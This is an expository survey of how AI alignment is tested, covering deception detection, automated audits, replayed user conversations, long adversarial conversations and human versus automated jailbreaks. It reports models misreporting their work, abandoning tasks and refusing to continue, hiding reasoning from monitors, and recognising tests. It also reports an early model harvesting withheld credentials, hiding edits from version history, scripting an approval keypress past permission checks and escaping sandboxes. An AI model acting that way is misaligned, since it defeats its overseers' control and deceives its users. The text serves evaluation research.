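The testers also have to recognise the flaw when it appears, which is hardest when the flaw is dishonesty. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, correctly identifying 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

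The judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, so they were biased towards belief as well as poor at telling the two apart. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.20, lower than the 0.36 of the hypothetical interrogators who picked the flawed model 60% of the time. If a speaker had a 10% chance of lying, a verdict of "truthful" from such a judge would lower it only to 8.8%.

Training can also make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, which makes its answers harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check a model's answers under time pressure, before and after it was trained on human feedback. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programming problems, but the model had not become better at either task. It had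 learned to produce answers that people approve of, although nobody had trained it to deceive.

A model can mislead experienced readers too. When peralice skimmed runs of Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work made the grader seem wrong. Only a closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions.

Questioners detect lies much better when they have evidence and use it well. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had police trainees question people who were either guilty or innocent of a mock theft. Some trainees had learned to withhold the evidence until the suspect had given an account, so that a liar might contradict it. These trainees judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others.

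A tester who has a log of an AI model's actions can use the same method, asking the model what it did and only then revealing that the log exists. Unlike a police officer, the tester can also put the same question to many fresh copies of the model. Copies that are inventing details will often invent different ones, although a model that has learned a fixed cover story could repeat it every time. Bond and DePaulo's 54% is therefore a good reason to doubt testers who judge by impression, but it probably underestimates the accuracy of testers who check facts.

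Visible reasoning may also help if the model writes it honestly. But 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Google's Gemini 4 Argon once wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Testers should treat an incriminating passage as much stronger evidence than a clean one.

### False alarms

Adversarial conversation can also produce misbehaviour that isn't misalignment. If a tester asks a model to write the part of a rogue AI and it writes a convincing plan to escape, it has done what the user wanted. The plan would be evidence of a flaw only if the behaviour continued in some form outside the story. The tester can end the story and see whether the model still defends the plan, or give the model an ordinary task in which it could actually take one of the plan's steps.

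Role-play and misalignment can be hard to distinguish. The AuditBench models were also playing a part, since the researchers had trained them to answer as PRISM-4, a fictional assistant with a hidden flaw. Knowing this wouldn't help a user who received invented citations from PRISM-4. The important question is whether the model misbehaves towards people who haven't asked it to role-play.

Leading questions, which shifted Mythos 5's rating of its own situation, can also cause false alarms. A tester who asks "Don't you resent being monitored?" should also ask a fresh copy of the model "Aren't you glad to be monitored?" in an equally pushy tone. If the model agrees both times, the tester has found a tendency to agree rather than resentment, though that tendency may itself be a flaw.

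Models may also confess to things that aren't true. One AuditBench tool was meant to make the target model more honest by altering its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. The altered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigating agent wasted time on false leads. Its success rate was 22.3% with this tool, down from 35.5% with plain conversation.

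A tester can measure a model's tendency to confess falsely by accusing it of flaws that it almost certainly doesn't have, such as a secret loyalty to an invented country. If the model admits to four out of ten made-up flaws, its admission of a suspected real one is weak evidence. The admission is stronger evidence if the model denies all ten, but ten trials are too few to rule out frequent false confessions. A model that confessed to a quarter of all false accusations would still deny ten in a row about 6% of the time.

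Investigators are also open to suggestion. The AuditBench agent did slightly worse, at 30.9%, when it could read summaries of earlier automated tests. In runs where it read them, it questioned the target model about a third as often as usual. In half of those runs, it used its questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. In one case, the summaries accurately described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery. Human testers with a list of famous AI failures in mind could easily make the same mistake.

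Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real, and in the original incident, some of them were. An honest mistake about what is real would be less worrying than indifference, but it would cause the same harm to the people affected.

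### What one reproducible failure is worth

The best defence of adversarial conversation is that it can reveal a flaw without relying on the assumptions needed to trust a clean result. If a model lies again when the tester regenerates its reply, this shows that the model lies in that situation, even if many other flaws remain hidden and the model often recognises tests.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and testing catches a real flaw 34% of the time, as in the study, while careful checks limit false alarms to 1% of sound models. A confirmed failure then raises the chance of misalignment to 79%, while a clean result lowers it only to about 7%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a failure would raise it to only about 27%. Much of the method's value therefore depends on ruling out role-play, leading questions and false confessions before reporting a failure.

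The AISI incident arose in a task, not in conversation, but it shows how much investigators can learn from a failure. Researchers re-created it, discovered the gap between Mythos 5's statements and its actions, and found similar results in models from other companies. AISI also stopped enabling internet access by default in its cyber tests. None of this required estimating how often Mythos 5 misbehaves in general.

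After training a model to avoid a failure, a developer has to check whether the flaw is gone. Replaying the original conversation isn't enough, because the model may have learned to handle only that conversation. New testers should test the same behaviour from different openings and in settings unlike the first test, and at least some of them should let the model act as well as talk.

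## Automated investigators and replayed user conversations

Testing every new model with many openings and in many settings takes more conversations than most developers can pay people to hold, so models now do much of this work. In an automated audit, an investigator model sets up situations for the model under test (the target), and a judge model scores the transcripts. OpenAI also tests without an investigator, by having a new model write the next reply in conversations that real users had with an older one.

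### An audit, step by step

Anthropic's April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview began with about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. In some, the investigator sought help with misuse. Others gave the target a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, imitated routine use, or put the target in odd situations that might bring out surprising behaviour. Two investigators each worked through the list, producing about 2,300 sessions per target.

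The investigator reads a description of a situation and builds it. It can write the target's system prompt, play the user, and invent tools and their results. It can also insert replies that the target never gave, to see whether the target continues in the same way. If an approach fails, the investigator can rewind the conversation or start again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations, and the target sees only the current one.

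In some sessions, Anthropic gave the target real tools on isolated computers, either a simple Linux desktop or Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Some of these sessions continued real ones in which an earlier model had acted recklessly.

The judge then scored each transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as deception of the user, self-preservation, reckless use of tools and refusal of harmless requests. Scores go up to 10, and Anthropic publishes the average for each dimension.

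Rare, serious failures and common, mild ones can produce the same average. If the lowest score is 1, a model that scores 8 in 23 of 2,300 sessions and 1 in the rest averages 1.07, and so does a model that scores 2 in 161 sessions and 1 in the rest. Anthropic therefore also plotted each session separately for one important combination, reckless actions and deception. It found no session in which the final Mythos Preview took a destructive action without fully disclosing it.

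Mythos Preview improved on earlier models on nearly every safety dimension. Its most harmful behaviours were writing harmful sexual content, producing fake grassroots political messages and answering detailed questions about making illegal drugs. These behaviours generally took long and delicate elicitation.

### Replacing the investigator

Anthropic had always used an older model with weakened safeguards as the investigator, partly so that no model would grade itself. But Mythos Preview was far better at the job, bringing out more surprising and concerning behaviour in more realistic scenarios. Anthropic therefore ran the audit once with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, even when it was also the target.

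Specific findings varied with the investigator, but the overall trends between models did not. There was no dimension on which Mythos Preview scored significantly worse than an older model in one audit and significantly better in the other. Anthropic also saw no sign that the investigator or judge favoured itself.

This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one investigator, but the check was lenient because the two audits could have disagreed considerably about the size of a gap without producing a significant reversal. Anthropic also changed the investigator and the judge together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Both were Claude models, which may overlook the same things. The stronger investigator found behaviours that the weaker one had missed, so when an audit or a conversation finds no problems, that partly reflects the skill of the investigator or tester.

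### Petri, the open-source version

Anthropic keeps its own scenarios private because future models might learn to recognise them if they entered the training data. In October 2025 it released a similar tool, Petri, with a smaller, public set of scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to keep the models being tested from recognising the test.

Petri can compare models from different companies. In April, Anthropic used it to run 362 investigations of each model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as investigators. Three judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript, and Anthropic averaged their scores to limit any bias towards one company's models. An early version of Mythos Preview had the best or close to the best safety scores. But the Claude models wrote more often than other companies' models that they might be in a test.

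In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. The handover coincided with version 3.0, which lets researchers adjust the investigator and the target independently (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to Anthropic, an add-on called Dish can test the target with the same system prompt and surrounding software it runs with in real use.

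More realistic materials make audits harder to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tested for reward hacking, or cheating on a task, using an investigator given real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how hard the transcripts were to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. The targets may have behaved the same whether or not the test looked real, or even the more realistic audits may have looked too much like tests to change the targets' behaviour.

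### Audit results since July 2026

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had better audit scores than Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on various dimensions. By September, the audit had grown to about 2,100 scenarios and 4,100 sessions per model, with Mythos 5 as the judge.

In Anthropic's September results, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It cooperated with misuse slightly more than Opus 5, more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't check, and was slightly more likely to bypass steps that required human approval. But it was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits, misreport the contents of files or claim to have finished work it hadn't.

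The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension. A conversation about personal finance also gets a score for harmful sexual content, so adding finance scenarios would lower the average for sexual content even if the model stayed the same. The averages don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. April's averages also aren't comparable with September's, because Anthropic had changed the scenarios, the investigators and the judge.

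### Where audits go wrong

Anthropic's September system card lists several limitations of its audit. The scenarios aren't a sample of real use, and flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Most sessions are in English. Few are very long, although a model may need many turns before it gives in to persuasion. When a scenario involves several AI agents, the investigator plays all of them except the model being tested, which may not reproduce how real agents affect each other. The audit also has too few tasks that a model can complete only by breaking out of its sandbox.

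Before publication, Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment assessment with its internal discussions. Mythos 5 rated the draft accurate but identified gaps missing from the list of blind spots, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviours that rare. Even if all 4,100 sessions were independent and showed no failures, they could rule out only failure rates above about 0.07%, and only in situations like those tested.

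Starting from real sessions makes an audit more realistic but can bias it. In April, the sessions came from Opus 4.6 and early versions of Mythos Preview. A new model that was just as reckless, but in different situations, would have looked safer than it was. Anthropic expected any bias to slightly favour Sonnet 4.6, which had supplied none of the sessions. In a separate test, Anthropic cut off coding sessions just before a destructive action and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive whichever model the session came from, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model that was.

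Another problem is that the target can suspect it is being tested. By the strict measure that cheema discusses, this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.

### Scripted pressure

An investigator improvises, so two models never face quite the same conversation. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) instead uses 904 written scenarios in which later messages can depend on the model's replies. The scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, acceptance of human oversight, and scheming.

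In one scenario, a user presents a business whose finances don't work. When the model points this out, the user claims experience with a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism despite this claim to authority. In many scenarios, a separate referee model decides whether to send the next message. For example, it might increase the pressure only if the model being tested has begun to waver.

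The researchers generated some scenarios with Petri and with Bloom, a tool that tests one chosen behaviour in depth, and wrote others by hand. People reviewed all the machine-written scenarios. Separately, 100 participants rated a sample of 100 scenarios for realism, with an average score of 4.10 out of 5.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Pass rates for the 24 models ranged from 42.8% for Mistral Large 3 to 90.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 78% of model pairs differed significantly. The test was therefore far from saturated in February 2026, although scores for harmful content and sandbagging were already near the ceiling. The two best models were too close to separate, as Opus 4.5 passed 89.9%, about one scenario fewer than Sonnet 4.5.

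To check the judge, the researchers had five people rate each of 50 transcripts. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the people's average scores. But the judge and the people often disagreed about which of a scenario's listed failures had occurred. Their agreement (F1) was only 0.11, where 1 is perfect. The scores may be good enough to rank models, but a developer who wants to know what went wrong should read the transcript.

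Petrova and Burden also found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation as the main exception. They conclude that alignment behaves like a single trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, however, found at least two traits in fixed safety tests. Their tests included harmless requests, on which overly cautious models do badly, and this may explain part of the difference. The use of a single judge may explain another part, since a model's general manner could raise its scores on every behaviour.

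### Conversations of a hundred messages

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how three open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B) respond when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. Each model faced two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

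For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, which produced a tree with 2,048 complete paths, and repeated this ten times. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request. Each path had 101 messages after the opening request, including 51 replies from the tested model. The table shows the share of safe replies.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
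| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each first-reply figure from the trees is based on only 20 replies (two from each of ten trees), so 85% means 17 safe replies. The drop is much too large for the small sample to explain. Most of it happened within the first six replies, but the share of safe replies kept falling long after that.

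As the conversations went on, the tested model's replies got worse even though Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, so the user did not simply become more aggressive. The researchers suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They caution that a harmless-looking follow-up question can still serve a harmful goal, and that their design can't isolate the cause.

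The late figures are also not attack success rates, because the conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, whereas a real attacker who had got the instructions might stop. The study used only two requests and one classifier, and no human checked its labels. It shows that a good first reply can be a poor guide to the fiftieth, though not that the leading closed models decline in the same way. Anthropic lists very long conversations among the blind spots of its own audit.

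### Replaying real conversations

Invented scenarios can't show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI estimates that rate from real conversations.

Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with a released model. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and a new, unreleased model writes the next reply. A GPT-5 grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. A separate automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't on the list. Once the new model is released, the same grader measures the rates in real conversations, so the researchers can check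 the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI included only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying information first. The researchers also left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the study's rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than conventional evaluations do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of the replays and 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional evaluations. The classifier was a separate copy of the model, so these figures measure how recognisable the transcripts were, not whether the tested model had identified the conversation as a test at the time.

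### How good the forecasts were

The researchers compared the replays with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a fixed test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the fixed test in seven. Three of the fixed test's six misses concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on that content, so the test was at its ceiling and couldn't register any change, although the rate in real use rose about eighteenfold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1.

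The forecasts of actual rates were less accurate. Here are four of those for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Content | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For the nine kinds of disallowed content, GPT-5.1's rates in use have a correlation of about 0.95 with GPT-5.2's, so assuming that nothing would change would also have done well.

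The researchers tested that assumption directly for GPT-5.4. The replays did better in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays had the smaller error in 8. The researchers had improved their method after GPT-5.4's release, but they finalized these forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected some of the figures used for comparison.

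The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between their replay software and the real product. They estimate that without such differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

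Calculator hacking is also the method's best new finding. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated search found it when they later replayed conversations with that model. At GPT-5.4's rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a team that read 400 ordinary replies would expect to see 0.14 cases.

### What replays miss

An accurate forecast shows that the researchers predicted how often the grader would later flag replies, which may differ from the true rate of bad replies. If the grader wrongly flagged 10 good replies in every 100,000, the forecast and the measured rate would still agree, but both would be about 10 per 100,000 too high. The grader also relies on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so it may miss deception by a model that doesn't write its reasoning down.

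Like a stored attack, a replayed conversation doesn't change in response to the new model. The new model writes only one reply, following earlier replies from the old model. If the decline that Salmani and Lewis observed comes from a model's own concessions, a replay could miss it, because the new model would be continuing from the old model's refusals. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but these experiments were preliminary and tested only how well the method predicts average rates.

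Long sessions with tools are harder still to imitate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses in replays of coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the simulator had the original session, the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

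Replayed conversations are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10% chance of including even one such failure. A new model may also have abilities that users of the old one never thought to ask for.

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the forecasts were right about which would misbehave less.

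## How human conversations compare with structured evaluations

Developers usually publish the results of human testing and structured evaluations separately, often for different versions of a model. For Claude Mythos Preview, however, Anthropic had security specialists and automated investigators examine the same early version on the same day. It then observed the model in everyday work and published what the tests had missed.

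### A day of testing before internal use

With earlier models, Anthropic let employees use a new version as soon as it looked ready in the tests that run during training, so early versions could work inside coding tools with a good deal of freedom. Because Mythos Preview was improving so quickly, for 24 hours Anthropic kept the first usable version out of tools such as Claude Code and gave access only to a small group of testers.

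The testers ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. One was a large automated audit, which they repeated with the model's internal signs of test awareness suppressed. They also measured the model's ability to evade safeguards, checked whether it was hiding dangerous skills, and had it respond to a week of real prompts that employees had given to coding agents. Security specialists did ad hoc red teaming, trying to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

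The model refused to help with either theft, even under pressure. In one case, given a malicious system prompt, it told the user about the prompt instead of acting on it. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes misrepresented its work, for example by inventing completed steps or submitting proofs it knew were wrong. The testers still found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, and employees got the model on 24 February 2026.

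### What the model did in use

The most concerning behaviour appeared only after that, in monitored internal use. Besides ending other people's evaluation jobs, early versions searched the memory of running programs for passwords and access keys, and in several cases obtained some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including keys for messaging services and source code. One version found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the change history. Another wasn't allowed to start a helper agent with its permission checks switched off, so it started one with the normal checks and wrote a script to press the approval key.

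The model had refused when the specialists asked it to steal keys, but in use it went looking, unasked, for access it needed to finish a job. According to Anthropic, attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access a task required or when a bug or outage blocked its progress. The company is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means, not pursuing a hidden goal. If so, the testers' conclusion about coherent goals was correct, but most of the danger came from the way the model tried to complete users' tasks.

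Automated monitoring gave these upper limits for how often such things happened, mostly in earlier versions of the model:

| Behaviour | Less than | Out of all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to get round a restriction | 0.01% | Completions (single outputs) |
| Starting a helper agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | 0.01% | Completions |
| Clear dishonesty, such as planting a security flaw and then "finding" it | 0.0002% | Completions |
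| Sharing confidential material through web pages that outsiders could open | 0.0002% | Completions |
| Clear cases of covering up wrongdoing | 0.0001% | Claude Code transcripts |

Even if the model tried to get round a restriction in exactly 0.01% of ordinary replies, a tester would have to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. For clear dishonesty, at 0.0002%, the tester would have to read about 1.5 million. Testers can find either behaviour in far fewer replies by choosing situations that provoke it, but they have to know which situations those are.

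### Why the tests missed it

Anthropic's main explanation is that the testing didn't put enough pressure on the model in long tasks with tools. The automated investigator can't easily fake a very long session convincingly. Many of the worst behaviours are also rare, so finding them takes a lot of transcripts. Restricting access to a small group limited the variety of the model's work, and having only 24 hours encouraged the testers to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic also concluded that it should have rehearsed the tests on an even earlier version of the model to fix problems with the tests.

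These incidents generally needed a task, an obstacle and a tool that could get around the obstacle. A tester in a chat window can describe all three, but the model then only has to say what it would do, and it loses nothing by saying the right thing. In a real session, it may already have worked on the task for hours when it meets the obstacle.

The replayed prompts came from real work, but they didn't reveal the problem either, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that employees had written them for less capable agents. Once people had Mythos Preview, they used it more broadly, often with more access and less supervision.

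Anthropic's automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that the model tried to bypass network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut its task in about 0.05% of training episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01%. At the 0.05% rate, an audit of 2,300 sessions would contain only one or two attempts, even if every session resembled a training episode. Anthropic had noticed loosely similar cheating before it released the model internally, but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use. The automated audit also elicited a sandbox escape by the same technique, but only when the investigator asked for one.

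Different methods also ranked the models differently. Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on nearly every safety measure in the automated audit. But Andon Labs, an outside company, tested earlier versions of Mythos Preview in a competitive setting, with instructions to pursue only a given goal, and found that they acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview was also more likely to continue an act of sabotage when the UK AI Security Institute started models partway through one. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer in general.

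These results don't fairly test adversarial conversation, because the human red teaming lasted a day at most and concentrated on two kinds of theft. A longer effort, with testers who gave the model difficult jobs on a real network, might have found the problem. Anthropic considers the 24-hour test worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals and more evaluations inside the software that employees use.

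### What users noticed

Several users of Mythos Preview also reported behavior that automated monitoring of its mood had missed. They said it had given up on a task, telling them that the work was too difficult and that it didn't wish to continue, and that it kept refusing even after several exchanges. For the monitoring, Anthropic had models classify its expressed emotion on a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. During use, the tone was negative in 1–2% of cases, almost always because the model was failing at a task.

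The emotion monitors detected none of these cases, but Anthropic heard of enough of them to suspect that they were not isolated incidents. The monitors were designed to detect distress, and they may have missed these cases because a model that calmly declines to continue may not sound upset. Users weren't checking for a predefined category of behavior, but they noticed when the model stopped doing the work they wanted done.

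Employees who gave feedback on the final version most often described the opposite problem, a model that kept trying when it should have waited for a person. Anthropic sees this as a milder, more frequent form of the serious incidents. Casual complaints therefore pointed to the right weakness, but they can't show how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many users saw it and didn't mention it. Outside partners in a small pilot reported no serious incidents, so casual use by a few people can also miss the problem.

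### Incidents that monitoring missed

Monitoring can find problems only in records that someone thinks to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three of them by examining about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. An AI agent helped with the search, which missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access.

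Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR. They contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January with an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

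The rate of such behaviour depends heavily on the situation. There were four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but Claude Mythos 5 went too far in nine of 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercise, which ran without the cyber safeguards of the public models, according to Anthropic. A few dozen runs of the right task can therefore reveal more about such behaviour than millions of ordinary transcripts.

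### People against automated attacks

Several studies have tested the same systems with both human testers and automated methods. They mostly concern jailbreaking, so they measure whether a determined user can make a model misbehave, not whether it misbehaves without being pushed to.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested defences that had reported single-digit attack success rates against automated, single-message attacks. Human red teamers who could hold a conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time on HarmBench requests. The researchers published 537 successful conversations, which were usually short, with 2,912 prompts in total and an average of 5.4 each.

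The comparison changed both the type of attacker, from programs to people, and the number of messages, from one to several. Some of the difference in results probably came from the extra messages, because Salmani and Lewis later found that automated conversations can also gradually overcome a model's defences. The study shows that a defence can look nearly perfect on a single-message test and fail in conversation, but it doesn't show that the attacker has to be human.

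*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Automated attacks that were tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund, in which people got past every defence they faced.

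Adaptation made the biggest difference in this study. The defences had looked strong against the original fixed attacks, but people and programs that could learn from failed attempts broke through. The perfect human record is less impressive than it sounds, because only one person among hundreds had to succeed.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security puzzles involving language models. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although people working by hand were sometimes much faster on puzzles that called for a creative idea. Only about 5% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the others, which could explain part of the gap.

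The balance has probably moved further towards automation since then. When Anthropic replaced its older investigator with Mythos Preview in April 2026, the audits brought out more surprising behaviour. But no published study seems to have given skilled people and a current automated investigator the same model, access and time, then compared the unprompted misbehaviour each found. Claims about whether people or programs find more misalignment therefore rest on experiments that tested something else.

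### What job interviews suggest

Psychologists who study hiring have compared free conversation with structured questioning for decades. In a structured interview, interviewers ask every candidate the same questions, based on an analysis of the job, and score the answers on a fixed scale. In an unstructured interview, each interviewer asks whatever seems useful. Researchers measure how well scores from each type correlate with later job performance.

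Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed this research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Employers see the job performance only of people they hired, which narrows the range of scores and makes their correlation with performance look weaker than it would be among all applicants. Earlier analyses had overcorrected for this. With more cautious corrections, the correlation with job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Both figures are lower than the 0.51 and 0.38 reported in an influential 1998 analysis, but the gap between them is wider.

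A correlation *r* can be turned into a more intuitive number. If interview scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, the chance that the better of two random candidates also gets the higher interview score is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A structured interview is right 64% of the time and an unstructured one 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither is very accurate, but structure more than doubles the improvement over chance.

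This is a good argument for giving adversarial conversations some structure when they are used to compare models. Testers could start with the same openings, spend the same time on each model and score the transcripts against written criteria. Much of the disagreement among testers and raters is the same kind of noise that structure removes from job interviews.

Research on job interviews gives weaker support for replacing free conversation with fixed questions in alignment testing than in hiring. Job performance is an average over months of ordinary work, and people differ on it a great deal, but alignment testers near the benchmark ceiling are looking for behavior that a model almost never shows. Suppose one employee in 1,000 commits a serious fraud, and an interview scores every fraudster below every honest employee. If the scores follow a normal distribution, even this perfect interview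 would have a correlation of only about 0.11 with fraud, because honest employees' scores vary widely for reasons unrelated to fraud. An interview could also predict average performance well and still be useless for detecting fraud, and the usual correlation coefficients wouldn't reveal the difference.

Structured interviews also depend on knowing what the job requires, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a new model can go wrong. Mythos Preview's search for withheld access keys, for example, wasn't among the thefts the specialists tried to provoke. A narrow range of scores is another obstacle. The psychologists could correct for the applicants who weren't hired because those who were hired still differed in their interview scores. If every model gets 99.9% on a fixed test, there is almost no variation in scores to correlate with later behaviour.

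### How OpenAI combines its methods

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides alignment evaluation into three parts. Fixed tests measure known risks. Monitoring of training and internal use, together with replayed conversations, shows how a model behaves in more natural conditions. Adversarial auditing stress-tests the model.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives more detail on how fixed tests and replays complement each other. Fixed tests are better for severe but very rare failures, because a tester can construct the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. In OpenAI's experiments, replays couldn't measure behaviour that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages. But fixed tests take considerable manual work, since each new risk needs its own prompts and setup. Replays need infrastructure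 that is built once, and covering more situations after that mostly takes more computing power.

Above that threshold, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were ten cases in 100,000 replies, for example, the forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. Williams and colleagues also compared the replay forecasts with estimates from the fixed test in four cases where the true rate had changed substantially, and the replay forecasts were closer in all four. If the two methods were equally good, the replay forecasts would still be closer in all four cases one time in 16.

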